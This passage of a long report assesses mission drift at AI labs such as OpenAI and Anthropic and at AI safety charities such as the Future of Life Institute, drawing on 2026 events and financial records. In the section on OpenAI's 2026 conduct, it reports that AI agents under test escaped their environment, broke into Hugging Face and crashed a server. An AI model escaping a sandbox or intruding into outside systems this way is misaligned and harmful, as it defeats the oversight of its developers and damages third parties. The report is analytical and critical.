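A trial might have revealed more about motives. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and pointed out that Musk owned a competing AI company.

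The early evidence on motives is mixed. In a 2015 email, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world, with "startup-like compensation" for the staff if the project worked. In 2017, he said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

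The email shows that OpenAI wanted to get there first and to pay people well from the start, which counts against the view that it was purely a research charity until money became a concern in 2019. But Altman's 2017 remark is just as clear about shareholders, and the company now has to weigh their interests in most of its decisions.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and had three years to act. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought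 substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that, because the claims were too old, jurors also didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped with a breach or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. The verdict is therefore not a finding that OpenAI kept to its mission.

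### Conduct in 2026

OpenAI's recent conduct is easier to assess than its founders' intentions. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's 2026 update reports that OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. It adds that the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July and that OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

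OpenAI was more careful afterwards. In August, it paused some training and evaluation and promised new safeguards as a forthcoming model, Astra, approached what the company classes as a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

This pause was direct safety work, and it slowed OpenAI in a close race. But the safeguards came late. OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, before any model reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI classed Astra as critical without having updated the framework. A company that cared only about growth might also have paused, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. A long pause over a danger the public didn't know about would be much better evidence of commitment to the mission.

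In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European Union rules. Unlike the older framework, it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. The older promise still stands, but OpenAI could face penalties under California law for breaking the newer policy, not for breaking the older promise.

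OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in, and Not For Private Gain reports significant turnover among the company's safety staff. People change jobs for many reasons, and rival labs want the same researchers, so these departures are weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

### OpenAI and the four signs

On paper, OpenAI does fairly well at stating conditions in advance, because its promise to assist a rival specifies what would trigger it. But it never named a sum at which it would stop putting growth first. The closest it came was its 2019 estimate that it would need $10 billion. Microsoft alone has since invested $13.8 billion, according to Gioino, and OpenAI's estimate of what it needs has risen to hundreds of billions.

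OpenAI's changes to its own rules are more telling, because rising costs can't fully explain their direction. It began selling products before AGI, removed the cap on investors' returns and gave up the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Each change made it easier to raise or earn money. After the board crisis of November 2023, OpenAI adopted a whistleblower hotline and a stronger policy on conflicts of interest, but neither limited its fundraising. When it kept a rule that investors might have disliked, such as the nonprofit's control, it did so after two attorneys general intervened.

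The Foundation's grants have grown quickly but remain below 1% of its assets. Its warrant gives it extra shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion when the Foundation received the warrant, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that this would lead the nonprofit to prefer speed when the public needed caution. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

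The record supports a finding of mission drift, at least from the purpose OpenAI announced in 2015. Goal displacement is plausible but not established, because the August pause and the safety committee's requests to delay releases are some evidence that OpenAI's leaders care about more than growth. We also don't know what they would have done with less capital. If OpenAI had never raised more than its $137 million, it might have become a small group that published good safety research, or its researchers might have left for Google. It would probably also have had no frontier models, so we would know even less about whether its leaders were willing to hold them back.

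## Case history: Anthropic and the argument that safety needs frontier models

Like OpenAI in its Charter, Anthropic argues that making AI safe requires working at the cutting edge, but it has made the case at much greater length. Seven people founded the company in 2021, and several of them had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argue, roughly, that researchers can do some essential safety work only on the most capable models, which a lab can't afford to build without revenue. They also argue that a careful lab at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law, so the world ends up safer than if the lab had never existed.

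### Research that needs large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for studying frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it.

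These are good reasons for some safety research, but *Core views* also describes useful work on small models. Anthropic had made progress with these on interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reaches its answers. It also planned to train dangerous traits such as deception into small models, because doing this with a powerful model would be risky.

Researchers might also get access to a frontier model without working for the company that builds it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. If this works well, a safety group could study the best models without building any. But nobody could have counted on such access in 2021, and a lab that grants it voluntarily can withdraw it.

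### Revenue and what comes with it

*Core views* says almost nothing about money. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found it unpersuasive because founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to speed up, and the company hadn't explained why it would resist them.

The incentives have since become enormous. Anthropic's October share-offering filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day of trading (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the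 biggest IPO ever*).

Before the offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them, so each new contract makes slowing down more expensive.

Anthropic also depends on companies it competes with. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter. Resource dependence theory predicts that Anthropic's decisions will gradually come to suit these companies.

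Some of the revenue comes from uses that directly reduce safety. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. That is roughly $2 billion of the about $33 billion it took in over nine months.

Staff may push a lab to stick to its safety mission. Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for that mission might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, but this one is plausible, and it counts against the theory that staff who hold shares mainly push a lab toward profit.

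### One more competitor

The most serious charge against Anthropic is that another strong lab makes all the others hurry. Anthropic seemed to accept this danger at first. It wrote in *Core views* that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then released Claude after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

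*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of a further reversal. It says they had repeatedly given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

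Outsiders can't check what the leaders said in private, and *Core views* promises less than the critics remember. It commits Anthropic to being "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, but not to staying behind the frontier. Still, the position has plainly changed. Amodei now argues that a leading company can do more to get its rivals to adopt good practices, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

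Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up. To explain why Anthropic wouldn't stop alone, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested perhaps an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if anyone else does.

We can use the same numbers to ask whether Anthropic should have entered the race. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of winning.

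| | If Anthropic wins | If a rival wins | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic never enters | – | 60% | 60% |
| It enters and rivals don't change | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| It enters and everyone hurries | 70% | 50% | 57% |

If the extra competition lowers every lab's figure by more than about seven percentage points, Anthropic's entry makes the world less safe, even though Anthropic is by far the safest lab. If Anthropic's example makes rivals more careful, the gain is larger than the table shows. Nobody knows the real figures, and people at other labs may well think theirs is the 80% lab.

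Anthropic's case for staying in the race to build frontier models is stronger than its case for having entered it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep the money they raised and the methods they developed to compete with it. So even if critics are right that Anthropic should not have entered the race in 2021, Amodei could still be right not to stop in 2026.

### Influence on rivals and the law

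Amodei calls his plan for influencing other companies a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its responsible practices attract researchers its rivals want to hire. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is a sensible way to use competition for talent, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

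The public evidence is better for rules about dangerous models. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Twelve companies have since published similar policies, following an international summit in Seoul in 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The summit deserves some of the credit, so we can't say how much Anthropic contributed.

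Rivals have copied the form more than the substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are based on the written policies and don't measure what the companies did in practice.

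California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own policy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Their agreement may not show Amodei's influence, because opinion had already moved. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, and in August OpenAI had paused some of its training. Agreeing in public also required very little of the other chief executives.

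### The promise to pause

Anthropic announced in *Core views* that it would soon commit publicly to building models past "a certain capability threshold" only "if safety standards can be met". The Responsible Scaling Policy turned this into a system of AI Safety Levels. Each level paired a degree of capability with the protections it required. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment.

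| Version | In force from | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a promise to pause if protections fall behind |
| 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025 | Revisions that keep the commitment to required protections |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; new public goals and regular reports on risk |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Four updates in about three months, with the same main parts as 3.0 |

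Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in version 3.0. The earlier policy had required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now thought this could backfire, because if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

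Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's promises get weaker as the models become more dangerous. For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to everyone. For models that could do the work of whole teams of top researchers, it plans much stronger security and monitoring but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

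A pause by one lab might achieve little, but any lab can use that argument, and it is close to Bethany McLean's argument about OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that standards could fall across companies if each measures risk relative to its competitors. OpenAI's May 2026 policy has a similar gap.

Anthropic still promises to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. If every lab made this conditional promise and could check on the others, it would work about as well as the old one, but for now each lab can wait for another to go first.

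Someone at Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. It also means the promise was never as firm as many people thought, and Anthropic presumably got some credit for the firmer promise they thought it had made.

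The timing complicates both sides' arguments. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while reckless ones race on, "has not yet arisen". So it didn't abandon the pledge during a ruinous pause. But it changed the rule before compliance had required much sacrifice, so nobody will find out whether the company would have complied.

### Evidence against displacement

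Anthropic has published a good deal of safety research, including work on interpretability, on finding models' weaknesses and on having AI systems help supervise other AI systems. It would have published little if it were only storing up capability for later. Anyone can use this research, including rivals, so Anthropic can't take it back if its priorities change. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy also requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

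Some of the research also helps sales. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Anthropic acknowledged in *Core views* that people dispute whether this was "really" safety research, and answered that later safety methods had built on it. Some of Anthropic's own methods did, but safety methods can also build on things that aren't safety research, such as faster chips.

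The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is harder to explain as good business. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

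Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is only about 2% of its 5,300 staff, but it is the kind of shift to safety work that a lab promises when it hires strong researchers to build products first.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but didn't stop its research. If Anthropic's presence in the race has brought those capabilities forward by at least a month, the delay offsets at most a tenth of that.

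Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project can both be right, since losing six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. The project's estimate of two or three days also leaves out the benefit Amodei mostly had in mind, which is better security. If that stops someone from stealing the model, it could matter much more than those few days.

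Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that maintaining this policy while AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second isn't independent support for the first. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

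Critics wanted much more. In September, Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

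The delay still surprised Mowshowitz, who had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. A month later, it slowed down for a while. The commenter who suggested the 80% and 60% figures thought slowing down had become easier because Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind and OpenAI had slowed by a similar amount. Restraint is weaker evidence of commitment when rivals are also slowing down, but Anthropic could have used the opportunity to pull ahead.

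### A lab without products

Safe Superintelligence Inc. tried to operate without revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 with two partners. They said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, roughly 2% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026.

This plan avoids the pressure to please customers. If the company following it produces important safety research on so little money, Anthropic's claim that safety work needs large revenues will look too strong. The claim will look more plausible if that company falls far behind or starts selling products early.

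But the plan is also a purer case of accumulation than Anthropic's. Investors get no return until the company builds something extremely powerful, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model. A lab that sells products at least lets people see how its models behave. Sutskever publicly supported *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests he doesn't expect any one company's good intentions to be enough.

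### Anthropic and the four signs

Anthropic was unusually good at stating its conditions in advance, but it later dropped the most important one. It now publishes safety goals and promises to grade itself on them, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". An outsider couldn't check Amodei's reason for the delay, a "higher standard of safety", either. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can justify needing as much money and computing power as its rivals have, whatever that turns out to be.

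Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has both loosened and tightened its conditions. The February change loosened a rule, while the delay, the transfers and the waiting period favored restraint. But the loosened rule was the one that would have bound Anthropic in a crisis, and the company can end the newer measures whenever it likes.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's safety work has kept up with its growth. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. If that fraction has stayed the same while revenue grew more than thirteenfold, Anthropic must be doing far more safety work than before. To check this, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish the share of its staff and computing power devoted to safety.

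Anthropic's leaders and staff have a lot to gain from growth, even though the founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. Growth would also be consistent with the company's legal purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the purpose includes building AI, a critic has to show that Anthropic is building it irresponsibly.

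Much of the evidence in Anthropic's favor comes only from Anthropic, including the decision to hold Claude back in 2022, the revenue that Amodei says it has given up for its mission, the effect of its hiring on rivals, the transfer of 100 employees, and the original November date for the training run. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one training run and would have needed a gap before the next. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, which is reasonable but doesn't prove the delay was real. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic showed them its earlier training schedule and let them report what they found.

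## Case histories: charities that stored up money, talent and influence

AI safety charities are much smaller than the frontier labs, and US law makes them file public accounts, so it is easier to trace what happened to the resources they gathered. Four cases are well documented: a seat that one grant-maker obtained on OpenAI's board, a career-advice charity that told readers to build up their skills first, a huge gift to a small institute, and a fund that lost its donor's fortune within a year.

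People remember these cases because something surprising or embarrassing happened, so the cases don't show how often accumulation goes wrong. Critics have little to write about when a charity spends its money on schedule and closes. The Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, decided in 2002 to spend everything it had. It gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. It funded health, education and human rights rather than AI safety, but it shows that a very rich charity can keep a promise to spend all its money.

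### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board for a few years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took the seat and later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of the purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

Critics immediately questioned the price. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the public support of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. On this view, Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over OpenAI while also giving OpenAI some of its own. Selznick found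 a similar exchange at the Tennessee Valley Authority.

Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI but gave $137 million in cash. If OpenAI received Open Philanthropy's whole grant in cash, the grant made up more than a fifth of that $137 million, and OpenAI would have needed the money more than the pledges suggested in 2017. That weakens Hoffman's argument about endorsement and strengthens a different criticism, that the grant helped OpenAI build powerful models sooner.

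Someone close to the funder, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, disputed this. This person thought OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, and would probably have gone to investors earlier or got more from its other donors. They added that the grant might even have slowed things down by delaying the for-profit company. A critic replied that frontier research is unpredictable, so a lab that can afford more experiments is more likely to find something impressive before its money runs out. Both accounts are plausible, and they differ over *a*, the risk added by building up capability.

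Karnofsky's influence is even harder to assess. The same insider said he made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He had one vote on the board, and during his term OpenAI created its capped-profit company, took Microsoft's money and began selling products. Outsiders don't know whether he opposed any of this, or whether OpenAI would have been less careful without him. One commenter recalled hearing that the seat had led to improvements that confidentiality agreements kept secret. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a funder could make the same claim about a seat that achieved nothing.

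Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and lost her seat after the board crisis of November 2023. Some critics think the worst mistake, more than the grant, was failing to fight harder for the seat, which they considered one of the most valuable things the safety community had.

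This doesn't look like goal displacement, because Karnofsky apparently began using Open Philanthropy's influence as soon as he joined rather than saving it for a better moment. The grant may have been so much larger than the others partly because good projects were scarce, as few AI safety organizations in 2017 could have used $30 million. Influence that depends on one person's position can disappear much faster than money. A charity with $30 million in bonds would still have had it after a founder's marriage became a conflict of interest. The yearly chance of losing a resource, *h*, is therefore probably higher for influence than for money.

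### Career capital

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, encouraged readers to gain "career capital" early, meaning skills, connections, credentials and savings that would let them do more good later. Here the resource is talent, and individuals accumulate it.

Some readers followed the advice too closely. In a review at the end of 2017, reproduced in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours reported that some of its most engaged readers were focusing on consulting, software engineering and technology startups. It thought these were rarely the best early jobs for people who cared most about its top problems, which included AI safety. It thought most of these people should go straight into work on those problems, or perhaps to graduate school.

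80,000 Hours listed this under misunderstandings of its views but accepted much of the blame. Its guide had put too much weight on flexibility. Its career ranking had placed consulting and technology startups at the top, so readers who took the ranking at face value hadn't really misunderstood it.

The charity gave several reasons for changing its emphasis. Someone who already knows which problem they want to work on gains more from experience in that field than from transferable skills. Many jobs that do good immediately also build career capital, so people often don't have to choose. And in some fields it had become more valuable to have a committed worker this year rather than next, so people who spent time preparing first gave up more impact.

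That last reason is *d* from the earlier calculation, applied to people. Suppose a year of a safety researcher's work becomes 20% less valuable with each year of delay. After three years it is worth about half as much, so someone who spends those years in consulting has to become nearly twice as effective to make up for the delay. If there is also a 15% yearly chance of losing interest, as among the people Savoie followed, they have to become more than three times as effective. They also have to make up for the three years of safety work they didn't do, and few consulting jobs teach people enough to do all this.

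Building career capital can also do harm. 80,000 Hours disclosed that, before 2019, one of its advisers had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person who got the advice published the research to advance their career and later regretted it, because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. Publishing it may have slightly increased the danger the person presumably hoped to reduce.

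Others thought 80,000 Hours risked overcorrecting. *The career and the community* (2019) argued that people often become influential through their wider career capital rather than particular skills. A government minister may know little about machine learning and still decide what a country does about it. Someone who trains only for safety research will be less able to take that kind of job or do something else if the research goes badly.

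*My mistakes on the path to impact* is a personal account of the opposite problem from the one 80,000 Hours had found. Its writer spent much of a degree on building the effective altruism community and deciding where to donate, and regretted making few attempts to gain skills or keep other options open. One person's regret can't settle the general question, but it suggests that the right amount of preparation depends heavily on where someone starts, which is hard to allow for in a popular guide.

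The evidence fits ordinary caution by readers who followed advice that was too general. 80,000 Hours also revised its advice to tell people to start sooner, when an organization that had come to value preparation for its own sake would have kept finding reasons for more of it. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach* describes a similar later change, in which the charity turned its focus to AGI and suggested that others consider plans that would produce results sooner. But the charity could only give advice, so the people who went into consulting had to decide for themselves whether to leave, and by then many would have been used to the salary.

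### Recruiting people who recruit

Field-building, which means attracting and training people to work on a problem, can be very efficient. If one person gives up a career in safety research to recruit three others into it, the field gains two researchers overall. But the three recruits may reason the same way and become recruiters too. Critics call this the "meta trap", in which a movement keeps adding people whose main job is to add people, and little of the original work gets done. Wiblin expressed the same worry with his comparison to a Ponzi scheme.

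Estimates of what long chains of recruiters achieve are also very sensitive to exaggeration. Suppose each recruiter believes they bring in three people who would not otherwise have come, but the real number is half that.

| Rounds of recruiting | Researchers the founder expects | Researchers actually added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 |

The founder would be wrong by a factor of two after one round and by a factor of eight after three. If each recruiter brought in fewer than one extra person, longer chains would produce less research than the founder would have done directly.

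80,000 Hours used to measure its success by counting readers who changed their career plans, with more weight for more important changes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the charity's 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the charity's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Many of these people already knew others in effective altruism, who would probably have helped them change careers anyway. 80,000 Hours called the overstatement the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. Five changes that had received its highest ratings did not meet its new standard.

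The earlier history of the measure illustrates what Warner and Havens expected from organizations with intangible goals. In 2016 the number of medium-value plan changes grew by 360%, but the number of high-value ones grew by only 50%. 80,000 Hours then set out to triple its weighted total in 2017 while also trying to produce more of the important changes. But its planned projects were better suited to producing minor changes, and important ones took one to three years to appear. It dropped the target halfway through the year. The target had begun to conflict with the charity's reason for wanting plan changes, though its staff noticed within months.

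Programs that train AI safety researchers have to answer the same question about their graduates. Suppose a program trains 100 people and 70 of them take jobs in AI safety. If 20 of the 70 run other training programs and 10 work at frontier labs on making models more useful to customers, 40 do direct safety work. If half of those 40 would have done it anyway, the program has added 20 people to direct safety work. An annual report could honestly include all of these figures, but a program that needs donors has good reason to lead with the 70.

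The 20 graduates who run other programs may still be serving the mission. When a field has only a few dozen people, a good teacher may achieve more than another researcher, and 80,000 Hours regretted having hired too few staff in 2020. But as the field grows, the share of graduates who go into direct safety work should rise, because there are fewer promising people left to find and more senior researchers to employ them. If a mature field still sends most of its recruits into recruiting, it is reasonable to suspect that recruiting has displaced the mission. A shortage of research jobs would produce the same pattern, so it would help to know how many graduates looked for research work and couldn't get it.

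### The Future of Life Institute and its $670 million

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns to reduce risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. From 2015 to 2020 it spent an average of about $1.9 million a year. Then Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network, gave it a fortune in cryptocurrency. The table combines the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* with the audited 2025 accounts in the institute's *Financial Statements*.

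| Year | Donations received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

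The institute's 2023 financial statement shows that $372.7 million of its 2022 spending consisted of grants to other charities, including a new foundation closely linked to the institute. This table alone is therefore misleading, because it makes it look as if the institute gave away nearly everything in 2022 and now has only about five weeks of reserves.

*Future of Life Institute*, a profile in Kindora's funder database, lists a $162.6 million grant from the institute to establish the Lightcone Foundation. The profile dates the grant to 2025, but the institute gave only $26.7 million in grants that year. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* reports that Lightcone already held $147.7 million in 2022, so the institute almost certainly made the grant that year. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, leads Lightcone, and the institute's executive director sits on Lightcone's board.

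About 44% of the grants in 2022 therefore moved money between accounts under overlapping control. The institute reported this as spending in its tax filing, but it isn't conversion, because it had not yet produced any safety work. How much of the gift has reached the mission depends largely on who received the other $210 million and whether they spent it or saved it too.

Lightcone has since passed money back to the institute. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to the institute of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, which match nearly all the institute's donations in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Lightcone gave it $45.2 million, or 99% of its income. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page discloses this in general terms, stating that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that the gift came without conditions and gave Buterin no role in the institute's decisions.

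Lightcone files its taxes as a private foundation, so it must pay out a minimum amount each year. The institute is not a private foundation and could have avoided this requirement by keeping the money, which is what a hoarder would have done. On $147.7 million, the 5% rule requires around $7.4 million a year, and Lightcone gave $10 million in 2022. But that was probably the $10 million grant Kindora lists to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs many donor-advised funds, accounts in which money can wait until the donor recommends where it should go. If the grant went into such an account, it satisfied the rule without reaching anyone who would do the work.

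Waiting lost the institute money at first. It lost $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021, and its later accounts show a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. Together, these losses equal 41% of what donors gave in 2021 and more than three times what the institute spent from 2023 to 2025. It probably couldn't have avoided all of them, because selling such a large holding of a cryptocurrency quickly can push down its price. Still, an organization that defends saving by citing its investment returns should remember that those returns can be very negative.

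The institute had a good reason not to spend the money immediately. It paid no salaries in 2020, and by the end of 2021 it held over a thousand times its 2020 budget. No organization that small could have chosen enough good projects in a year to spend it all. At least until 2023, the delay looks like caution combined with a shortage of staff to find projects.

The Future of Life Institute's later spending is stronger evidence against displacement. Its spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. *2024 FLI Audited Financials* lists $7.3 million in grants to other charities, and that figure rose to $26.7 million in 2025. Kindora appears to put Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million. If that is about right, Lightcone's 2025 grant to the institute was roughly a quarter of those assets, and giving at that rate would use them up in about four years unless its investments grew.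 That rate is well above the 10% a year that Trammell's rule of thumb suggested for donors who face drift and a 2040 deadline.

Leaders did benefit from the larger organization. None of the institute's officers took a salary in 2020. In 2024 the executive director earned about $475,000, and Tegmark received about $458,000 from related organizations. Core and colleagues would expect higher pay at a charity with a large reserve. But an organization with an eight-figure budget needs someone to run it full-time, which the institute may not have needed in 2020, and the two leaders' combined pay is about half of one percent of Lightcone's assets.

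The endowment also seems to have made the institute more independent, as resource dependence theory predicts. It refuses donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, although Musk paid for its first research grants. The institute writes that it continually seeks to diversify its funding, but 99% of its income still comes from a single foundation.

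### The FTX Future Fund

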